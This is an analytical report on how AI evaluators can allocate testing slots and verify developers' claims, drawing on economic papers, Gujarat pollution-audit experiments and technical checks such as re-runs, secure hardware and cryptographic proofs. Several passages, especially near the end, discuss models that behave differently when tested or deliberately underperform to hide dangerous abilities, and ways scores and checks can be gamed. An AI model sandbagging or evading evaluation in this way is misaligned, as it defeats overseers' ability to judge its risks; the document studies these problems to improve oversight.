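The proofs assume that audits always expose a lie and that there are so many applicants that no single report changes the overall pattern. Neither assumption fits frontier developers, who are few and whose models can behave differently when tested. Das and colleagues list small groups and unreliable audits among the open problems. Their formulas are better evidence for how audit rates should vary with gains and penalties than for any particular rate.

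### Pollution inspections in India

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in Gujarat that compared random inspections with inspectors' own choices. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required that the extra inspections be random. The other plants continued under the usual system.

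In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the experiment's treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for violating pollution standards. But the regulator did not find more of the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit, and compliance rose only slightly.

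The researchers suspected poor targeting. Left to itself, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model the regulator's behaviour. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

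Penalties help explain the difference. According to the 2014 version, the costs of regulation fell largely on extremely polluting plants. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group, because random visits reached fewer of the worst offenders. Doubling an ordinary violator's small expected penalty still leaves it small. Similarly, in the inspection game, raising the inspection rate from 10 to 20 per cent has no effect on a developer that would be deterred only at 30 per cent.

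The regulator achieved this with what the researchers call poor information about plants' pollution, and they conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. An AI evaluator may not need very good information either. If one model in ten is dangerous, inspecting one at random finds it 10 per cent of the time. A screening test that picks it out 30 per cent of the time does three times as well.

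The experiment supports using even rough signs of danger, such as capability benchmarks or a developer's record, to decide whom to inspect. The factor of three is less likely to carry over to AI. It comes from a simulation of one state's industry, where the regulator could return to the same plant year after year. An AI evaluator may get one chance to test each model, and the next model may have new abilities. Targeting by reputation could also miss a newcomer. Keeping a few inspections random would let the evaluator learn about developers it doesn't suspect, though it would find fewer dangerous models in the short run.

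Targeting was worthwhile in Gujarat because the Indian regulator could also enter plants and punish them. An institute that needs a developer's permission to evaluate its models has neither power.

### Testing as a condition of release

A law that forbids release without a test solves the problem of refusal, since a developer that refuses can't sell its product. But testing every model thoroughly would waste time and expert labour. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether to permit full release or only a test with a limited number of users. If it requires a test, it then uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or order its withdrawal.

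In their model, developers tend to be more optimistic than society about the harm their products will do to others. For example, suppose a million people could use a product over two periods. Each user gains 1 per period, which the developer collects through the price. Each user also causes either 0 or 4 in harm to others per period. The regulator considers the two equally likely, while the developer puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent. A test with n users reveals the level of harm with probability √(n/500,000), capped at 1.

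The regulator expects each user to suffer harm of 2, twice the benefit, so it won't permit immediate release. Each test user therefore adds an expected net harm of 1. But if the test reveals that the product is harmless, a million people can use it in the second period. The regulator would choose 125,000 test users, which gives the test a 50% chance of revealing whether the product is harmless. The expected net benefit over both periods is then 125,000.

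Charging the developer for the harm that actually occurs would lead it to the same choice if it shared the regulator's beliefs. But the developer thinks it will probably never have to pay. It expects to pay only 0.4 per user and earns 1, so it releases the product to everyone at once. Under the regulator's beliefs, the expected loss is 500,000, even though the developer would withdraw a harmful product in the second period.

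The regulator could instead set the charge at its own estimate of the harm, which is 2 per user before the test. Immediate release would then be unprofitable, but the developer still thinks the test has a 90 per cent chance of finding the product harmless. So it wants 405,000 test users, more than three times the right number, and the expected net benefit falls to 45,000. Guerreiro and colleagues had warned in a 2025 version of the paper that such taxes could cause too much experimentation.

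An extra charge of 0.8 per test user would bring this developer down to 125,000 test users, but it would bring a developer that shares the regulator's beliefs down to about 39,000. A single rate is right for at most one belief, so the regulator has to know which kind of developer it faces. Asking won't help, because an optimist can lower its tax by claiming to be a pessimist.

A cap of 125,000 test users works for both developers. Without a tax, each wants to sell to as many people as it can, so both test on the full 125,000, and the regulator doesn't have to ask what they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a cap followed by conditional approval achieves the best outcome in their model, while a tax in proportion to the number of users generally does not. A tax that confiscated all revenue from a developer with the wrong number of users could also achieve it, but would in effect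 be a cap. The cap also still works under limited liability, which further weakens charges for actual harm.

"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's estimate of 10 per cent is correct, immediate release would produce an expected 1.5 million, compared with only 525,000 under the two-stage rule. The rule works despite the disagreement but doesn't determine whose estimate is right, so its appeal depends on whether regulators judge the risks better than developers, or at least have less reason to play them down.

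The test in the model also differs from an outside evaluation because it exposes the public to a small version of the harm and relies on the harm being proportional to the number of users. This suits a product that might mislead its customers or spread false information. If a single test user could build a biological weapon, an evaluation in a secure laboratory would have to come first. If the developer publishes an AI model's weights, nobody can withdraw the AI model after the first period. For irreversible releases, the optimal rule is to permit only those whose expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

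Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of voluntary limited testing. They consider the EU's regulatory sandboxes close to their rule, whereas the United States relies more on liability after the fact. More than 50 financial regulators have set up sandboxes since Britain's began in 2015.

The model has only one developer, so it has no queue for tests. If five developers each need a month-long evaluation before release and the institute can test one AI system at a time, the last will wait four months for its test to start. Mandatory testing therefore makes the allocation problem more urgent. The first stage can ease it by exempting low-risk systems, but a regulator under pressure from a long queue may start to exempt riskier ones too.

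### Rewarding the safer of two models

A regulator can also make developers want to take part. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) starts from a minimum safety standard that every model must meet before release. With only a minimum, no developer has a reason to exceed it, so the paper adds a contest. The regulator pairs the approved models at random and gives a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster review, to the safer one in each pair.

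The paper calls this an all-pay auction because a developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model safer, which it can't recover if it loses. In equilibrium, every participant spends more than the minimum. A developer that values the bonus at v spends

p + vF(v) − ∫₀^v F(z) dz,

where p is the cost of meeting the standard and F(z) is the share of participants that value the bonus at z or less.

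If the standard costs 0.3 and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the formula becomes 0.3 + v²/0.8. This assumes that release alone is worth more than 0.3 to every developer, so all of them take part. A developer that values the bonus at 0.2 spends 0.35, and one that values it at 0.4 spends 0.5. On average, developers spend 0.067 above the minimum and expect a bonus worth 0.133, so half of the bonus's expected value goes into extra safety.

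Bornstein and colleagues report that the contest can raise participation by 15 per cent and spending on safety by 20 per cent, compared with a minimum standard alone. These figures come from simulating 100,000 developers that follow the equilibrium formulas, so they illustrate the theory rather than test it on real companies. The gains are largest when the standard is moderately expensive to meet and disappear when it is almost free or almost unaffordable.

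The mechanism needs a measure of safety that ranks models correctly. The paper assumes that spending more always makes a model safer, that a single score captures the result, and that developers and the regulator test with data from the same source. It supports the last assumption by citing standard benchmarks for problems such as toxic language and bias. A common score may be adequate for those problems, but no comparable score exists for whether a model will deceive its supervisors or help an expert make a weapon.

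Measurement errors weaken the incentive. If the score ranks two models correctly half the time and randomly the other half, the extra spending in the example falls by half, to 0.033. A biased score is worse, because developers can win the bonus by training for the benchmark, and the most successful may have neglected every danger the benchmark leaves out. Bornstein and colleagues leave the evaluation procedure to future work and suggest using audits and the threat of legal action to keep developers truthful.

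The contest doesn't save any slots either, because the regulator has to test every model before it can compare them. Another version of *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* adds a common submission deadline and has the regulator review all the models together after it. With five submissions and one team of evaluators, that would either delay all five releases or leave each model with a fifth of the team's time.

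## Verifying reports and evaluation results

Suppose a developer tells an evaluator that its staff spent a month trying to get a model to carry out cyberattacks, that the model completed 12 per cent of the tasks, and that customers will get the same model. The evaluator has three claims to check: that the developer investigated, that it reported what it found, and that the result is accurate for the model it releases. Evidence for one may not support the others. Computing records could show a month of testing even if the developer left out its worst results. A complete set of results could come from one afternoon of easy tests. And a thorough, honest report could describe an earlier version of the model if the developer retrained it a week before the release.

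The economic theory of costly verification is mostly about whether people report what they know. It can help an evaluator decide which reports to check when every check takes expert time.

### Checking only the strongest claims

In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) studied how to give away a single good without charging for it. Everyone wants the good, and each participant privately knows θ, the giver's gain from choosing them. The giver can learn a participant's θ exactly, at a cost. For an evaluation slot, θ is the value to the evaluator of testing a developer's model, including any protection for the public. The best rule does not depend on how much the developer wants the slot.

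Under that rule, the evaluator chooses a favoured developer and a threshold in advance. If no other developer reports a type above the threshold, the favoured developer gets the slot and the evaluator checks nobody. Otherwise, the evaluator checks the highest report, which may come from the favoured developer, and gives that developer the slot if the report is true. If it is false, another developer gets the slot. For example, an institute might plan to test the largest company's next model unless another company makes a strong case for testing its own.

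To find the threshold, suppose A is the favoured developer, checking a report costs k, and the best rival is worth v after the cost of checking it. The evaluator can give A the slot unchecked, which is worth E[θ] on average. Or it can ask A for a report too and check whichever is higher, which is worth E[max(θ − k, v)]. The threshold is the v at which these are equal. If θ* is the cutoff type, so that v = θ* − k, then

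E[θ] = E[max(θ, θ*)] − k.

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that this is the same as

∫₀^θ* F(x) dx = k,

where F(x) is the probability that a type is below x and the lowest possible type is 0. If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a check costs 0.08, the condition becomes θ*²/2 = 0.08. The cutoff type is then 0.4, and the threshold net of the checking cost is 0.32. At that point, an unchecked slot for A is worth 0.5, and checking the higher report is worth 0.58 − 0.08, which is also 0.5.

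Suppose A and B are the only developers. If B's type is 0.3, it could claim 0.9, but the evaluator would check the claim and refuse B the slot. A has no reason to lie either, because it gets the slot whatever it says when B reports less than 0.4, and can win only by passing a check when B reports more. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, give a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best. They also show that the evaluator does just as well with a rule under which reporting honestly is each developer's best choice, whatever the other developers' types are.

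The evaluator needs fewer checks when it favours one developer. Let p(θ) be the chance that a developer of type θ gets the slot, and let φ be the lowest such chance among that developer's types. A developer that falsely claims to be θ gets the slot only if the evaluator doesn't check it. The evaluator therefore has to check a claim of θ with probability p(θ) − φ, which leaves a liar with a chance of φ, no better than any type gets by being honest. For A, φ is 0.4, so the evaluator checks a report of 0.9 half the time. It has to check the same report from B every time B would otherwise win, because B's φ is 0.

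The table compares the rule with a lottery and with always checking the highest report, after subtracting the cost of checks. It assumes that developers already know their types.

| Developers | Cost of a check | Cutoff type | Lottery | Always checking the highest report | Favoured-developer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.753 | 0.754 |
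| 2 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.500 | 0.367 | 0.522 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.569 |

With five developers and a low cost per check, at least one rival almost always exceeds the cutoff, so the evaluator makes a check 97 per cent of the time and the choice of favoured developer hardly matters. Having a default is more useful when checks cost more, and if a check costs 0.5 or more, the evaluator should give the slot to the favoured developer without checking anyone.

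A favoured developer may still have little chance of getting the slot. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, the favoured participant gets the good only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, because its rival nearly always exceeds the threshold. But every participant would rather be favoured than not. Other things being equal, the evaluator should favour the developer that is most expensive to check, so developers gain by making themselves hard to check.

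Suppose B keeps poor records and restricts access to its model, which raises the cost of checking B from 0.08 to 0.125. B's threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.375, so the evaluator should now favour B instead of A. B's chance of getting the slot rises from 42 to 58 per cent, while the slot's net value to the evaluator falls from 0.608 to 0.601. An evaluator could prevent this by setting documentation standards and refusing to favour any developer that misses them, although its allocation rule would then no longer be the best for the costs it faces.

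### When a liar keeps part of the gain

The rule applies when a developer caught lying loses only the slot. If the evaluator can also impose a fine, it needs fewer checks. Suppose a developer's value for the slot doesn't depend on its type, and the fine equals that value. Under Ben-Porath and colleagues' formulas, the evaluator then needs only half as many checks for a given allocation, as if each cost 0.04 instead of 0.08. The cutoff falls to 0.28, and with five developers the slot's net value rises from 0.754 to 0.793.

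An evaluator may instead discover a lie only after the evaluation has begun, when the developer has already received some of the benefit. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) consider this case in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. In their model, the principal learns the winner's true type free of charge after awarding the prize, but can take back only part of its value.

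Suppose an evaluator can take back half of what a developer wins by exaggerating. Developers then have no reason to exaggerate as long as doing so no more than doubles their chance of winning, so the most dangerous models can have at most twice the chance of the safest ones. With five developers and types spread evenly between 0 and 1, the evaluator should shortlist every developer that reports more than 0.586, add about half of the others at random, and draw the winner from that list. A developer above the threshold wins 28 per cent of the time, and one below it 14 per cent.

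The slot is worth 0.586 on average under this rule, compared with 0.5 in a lottery and 0.833 if it always went to the model with the highest type. Having more applicants, even fifty, would not raise the average, because the limit on the penalty would still stop the evaluator from favouring the most dangerous models more strongly. If the evaluator could take back four-fifths of the benefit, the average would rise to 0.691. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk find that with few applicants and stronger penalties, it is better to choose the highest report but ignore differences among very high reports and among very low ones.

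Li (2017), in *Essays in Mechanism Design*, combines limited penalties with costly checks. If a liar loses only a share of the good's worth, the evaluator has to check more often, and the effective cost of a check is its actual cost divided by that share. With a share of one half, a check that costs 0.08 affects the best rule as if it cost 0.16. The bar for the shortlist rises to 0.704, and the slot's net value falls from 0.754 under full penalties to 0.544. The weaker penalty therefore reduces the value by 0.21, whereas the cost of checking under full penalties reduced it by only about 0.08.

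Whenever possible, an evaluator should check a developer's claims before starting work, because it can then withhold the whole slot if a claim is false. If it has to rely on later checks, it could give access in stages and end the evaluation when it finds a false claim. This limits how much a dishonest developer can gain, but the evaluator will already have spent some of its time on the wrong model.

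### Honest developers that know little

Even perfect checks of developers' reports may give developers no reason to investigate. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that a participant's type can also be its best estimate given what it knows. So a developer that hasn't investigated can truthfully report 0.5, and a check will confirm that it has no better information.

In the earlier example, A is the favoured developer, B is its only rival and a check costs 0.08. Suppose developers want the slot mainly for credibility, so it is worth 1 to either developer, however risky that developer's model is. Investigation costs 0.05, as in the baseline.

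If A has investigated and B has not, B reports 0.5. This is above the cutoff, so B wins whenever A's type is below 0.5, which happens half the time. If B does investigate, it wins only 42 per cent of the time, because it loses whenever its type is below 0.4, even if A's type is lower still. B would therefore refuse to investigate even if doing so cost nothing. A can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 58 per cent by investigating, a gain of 0.08, which exceeds the cost.

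The evaluator would benefit if B also investigated, because the slot's value after checks would rise from 0.545 to 0.608. But under the rule, B is worse off if it provides that information.

If the slot were instead worth θ to each developer, investigating would help both win it when it was worth most to them. A would gain 0.094 and B 0.062, both more than the 0.05 cost of investigating. A rule that produces honest reports may therefore work well if developers want help with dangerous models, but badly if they mainly want an evaluator's endorsement.

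The evaluator could refuse the slot to any developer that can't show it has investigated. B would then have a 42 per cent chance of getting the slot if it investigated and none if it didn't, so it would investigate. But the evaluator would have to verify the investigation and, as with subsidies, spending records wouldn't show how thorough it was.

An evaluator could test how well a developer's red team searches by planting flaws in a copy of the model and seeing whether the team finds them. Rahman proposed a similar theoretical scheme in 2012, in which a principal secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Suppose a thorough team finds each planted flaw 80 per cent of the time and a careless one 20 per cent. With three flaws, the thorough team finds at least two about 90 per cent of the time, and the careless team about 10 per cent. In the example, a bonus of 0.17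 for finding at least two would be enough to make B investigate, even without a rule that excluded uninformed developers.

The red team must not have the original model, or it could find the flaws by comparing the two. The planted flaws also need to resemble real ones, because a team that is good at finding secret trigger phrases may still miss a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

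An evaluator can hire auditors to check reports and results, but then it needs to know whether the auditors are honest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested ways to make auditors honest, in an experiment in Gujarat conducted alongside the one on random pollution inspections.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors. Plants that reported a payment gave an average of about 24,000 rupees, roughly $480 at the time. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Their interviews with auditors and plants suggested that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, too little to pay for the required measurements.

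The researchers studied 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. It assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the original. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

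Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59 per cent of the repeated readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring auditors who were more honest. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

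This is strong evidence that how auditors get work affects what they report. It doesn't show which part of the new system was responsible, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. They argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor who needs plants to hire it again has a reason to be lenient even if someone repeats a few of its readings, and random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. Comparisons over time suggest that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit, but those comparisons were not experimental.

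The system also worked because the regulator could act on what it learned. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. However, the reform did not end false reporting. Under the new system, 39 per cent of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeated readings.

Many AI evaluators work under conditions closer to Gujarat's old system, since developers choose which evaluators get access. The six companies that agreed to hire safety auditors may also choose their own. A central fund could collect fees from developers, assign evaluators and pay for repeat tests. If the labour for an evaluation costs $280,000, as estimated earlier, fully repeating one evaluation in five would add $56,000 to the average cost.

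Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and all used the same standard procedures. Only a few organisations can test frontier models, and their expertise differs. Accuracy is also harder to judge. If two instruments give very different readings for the same chimney, one of them is probably wrong, whereas two honest red teams may find different flaws in the same model. An evaluator could repeat the parts of a test that produce a number but would need expert reviewers for the rest.

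### What technical checks certify

Evaluators can also use technical methods to check a result. Each of these methods supports a fairly narrow claim.

| Method | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent re-run | Another team got a similar result with the same test on the model it received | Whether customers will get that model |
| Withheld test set | The developer did not train the model on these questions, provided they stayed secret | Whether the questions cover the important dangers |
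| Secure hardware | A particular program ran on a particular model file and produced this output, provided the chip is sound | Whether the developer hid other runs |
| Cryptographic proof | The output follows from a stated calculation on a model file that the developer fixed beforehand | Whether the calculation was a good test |

A re-run needs about as much computing as the original test, but less labour, because the questions and tools already exist. A re-run becomes expensive when the test gives the model a large computing budget, and AISI's results suggest that such budgets matter more for newer models.

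Repeating a sample of a developer's tests can catch widespread dishonesty. If a developer has falsified 10 of 100 results, a team that repeats 20 chosen at random will include at least one of the false ones about 90 per cent of the time. But models often give different answers to the same question, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied. If a model succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, two honest tests of 100 attempts each can differ by 12 percentage points by chance, so a developer that reports 20 per cent instead of 30 might escape detection. With 1,000 attempts in each test, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points.

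Writing a secret test takes expert time, and keeping it secret limits how evaluators can use it. If they send the questions to a developer's computers, the developer may be able to record them. If they ask for a copy of the model instead, the developer has to trust them with its most valuable property.

Secure hardware can help with this problem. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't normally read. The chip then uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement identifying the program and the files it used. An evaluator could run secret questions on a secret model this way, and neither side would see the other's files. Some recent data-centre chips for AI have this feature, and the protection usually slows a large model much less than a cryptographic proof would. Engineering is likely to be the larger expense, because a frontier model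 runs on many chips, and both the chips and the connections between them need protection.

Both sides also have to trust the chip manufacturer and the physical security of the data centre. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections on such chips, sometimes by attaching equipment to the computer's memory. A developer that owns the data centre has the physical access to do the same, so an evaluator might want the tests to run on a third party's machines.

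A developer can use a cryptographic proof to show which model file produced its test answers, without requiring trust in a chip. It first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the file without revealing it. After running the test, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the answers came from that file, which anyone can verify without learning anything else about the model.

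The drawback is that producing the proof takes many times as much computing as running the model. If it took a thousand times as much, proving every answer in a test that costs $10,000 to run would cost $10 million. The developer could instead commit to all its answers and then prove a random 1 per cent of them, for $100,000. That would probably expose a developer that had changed many answers, but not one that had changed two or three. For frontier models, such proofs seem better suited to spot checks than to whole evaluations.

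A fingerprint alone takes little effort and partly solves the problem of last-minute changes. The evaluator can record the fingerprint of the model it tests and compare it with that of the released model. But any change to the file produces a different fingerprint, so the comparison can't distinguish a harmless repair from a dangerous retraining. It also misses changes to the product's instructions, filters and tools, which are outside the model file. And if customers reach the model over the internet, they can't tell which file is producing the answers unless the developer uses secure hardware for the public service too.

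None of these methods shows that a developer reported everything it found. A developer that can choose which runs to show could mislead evaluators with genuine proofs, much as companies described in *The Leaderboard Illusion* could publish only their best scores. To check that nothing was left out, the evaluator would need a complete record of the developer's tests, which it could seek, for instance, by requiring the developer to register each test before running it. Secure hardware could sign every run in the sequence, but a developer could still test the model on other machines.

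### Tests that developers cannot predict

A secret test can also influence what developers work on before they take it. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models a developer that knows of some dangers or skills the evaluator has no test for. If the evaluator always publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer will concentrate on those. The paper proves that when the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, no fixed set can guarantee the best outcome for society.

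The proposed solution is to draw the test at random and reveal it only after the developer has finished its model. The developer therefore prepares for all the tests it thinks the evaluator might have.

Suppose ten dangers matter equally and the evaluator can test for six. The developer has ten units of effort, and its model's safety against each danger is the square root of the effort put into it. If the evaluator publishes its list of six tests, the developer puts 1.67 units into each tested danger and nothing into the others, so average safety across all ten is 0.77. If the evaluator keeps the list secret and the developer thinks each danger is equally likely to be tested, it puts one unit into each and average safety rises to 1.

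The improvement depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator can test. Once the developer learns that only six tests exist, it will go back to preparing for those. Truong and colleagues show how repeated testing brings this about. A score based on one question is too noisy to be useful, so the evaluator has to use several, but the developer learns more about the kinds of test to expect from every question revealed.

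Suppose there are |F| possible tasks and the evaluator reveals k of them in each round. If the developer knows of every task and starts with accurate beliefs about what matters to society, the loss from its growing specialisation after t rounds is at most

4B × kt / (kt + |F|),

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. The loss can never be more than B in any case, so the formula is informative only while kt is less than a third of |F|. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 questions a round, it stops being informative in the seventh round. With 10 questions a round, it lasts until the thirty-fourth, but chance variation in the score is more than twice as large.

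New questions of the same kind would only delay the problem, because the developer also learns which kinds of task the evaluator favours. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep adding kinds of task they previously missed, using outside feedback. For AI safety, that feedback could come from incident reports or from researchers who find new attacks.

Apart from the proofs, the evidence comes from a partly simulated experiment based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, which does not test how companies respond. The model also assumes that a developer can raise its score only by really improving at the task. That seems reasonable for coding or translation, but a developer that wants a low score for dangerous abilities may be able to hide an ability without removing it. Random tests would make hiding it harder, since the developer would have to anticipate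 more kinds of question.

### When scores decide releases

A score becomes less reliable when something important depends on it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) analyses systems in which today's monitoring results determine what an AI agent is allowed to do tomorrow, which changes how the agent behaves while it is monitored. A developer that needs a good result before it can release a model also behaves differently during evaluation.

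Auditors in Gujarat reported false readings that were just low enough to pass. Under the usual system, 73 per cent of their readings for airborne particles were between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, but only 19 per cent of the repeated readings fell in that range. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because writing down a passing number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

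Suppose an evaluator scores models for danger from 0 to 100 and blocks any that score above 50. If true scores are spread evenly, the models that pass have an average score of 25. But if developers can lower a score by up to 10 points without making the model safer, models with true scores up to 60 will pass, and the average true score of those released will be 30. The evaluator could lower the limit to 40, which would again stop models with true scores above 50. However, a model with a true score of 45 would then fail if its developer refused to manipulate the test.

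The evaluator could also reveal less about the results. Tian finds that better monitoring gives the designer more options, but that disclosing everything it learns isn't always best. If developers see only whether they passed, they will find it harder to work out which small changes lower the score, but also harder to fix real dangers. An evaluator might therefore give details of serious flaws but keep the exact score and the questions secret.

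Whether a developer wants a higher or lower score also matters. Tian builds on work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, in which a capable AI agent can imitate a less capable one, but not necessarily the reverse. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the evaluators may not have found the right prompts, the developer may have trained it to refuse, or it may be deliberately underperforming. Even the developer may not know about deliberate underperformance. Independent re-runs, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs could all confirm the low score, because the model did produce those answers.

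High scores for dangerous abilities are therefore more trustworthy than low ones. This is a reason to use them to allocate evaluation slots, because a developer that wants a slot has to demonstrate an ability that its model may not have. But if the same score also determines whether the developer can release the model, the developer has a reason to hide the ability. An evaluator could reduce this conflict by using a quick capability test only to decide which models need a full evaluation, and basing any advice about release on the full evaluation. A developer that expected the full evaluation to go badly would still have a reason to do poorly on the quick test, so the evaluator would need to select some low-scoring models at random for full evaluation.
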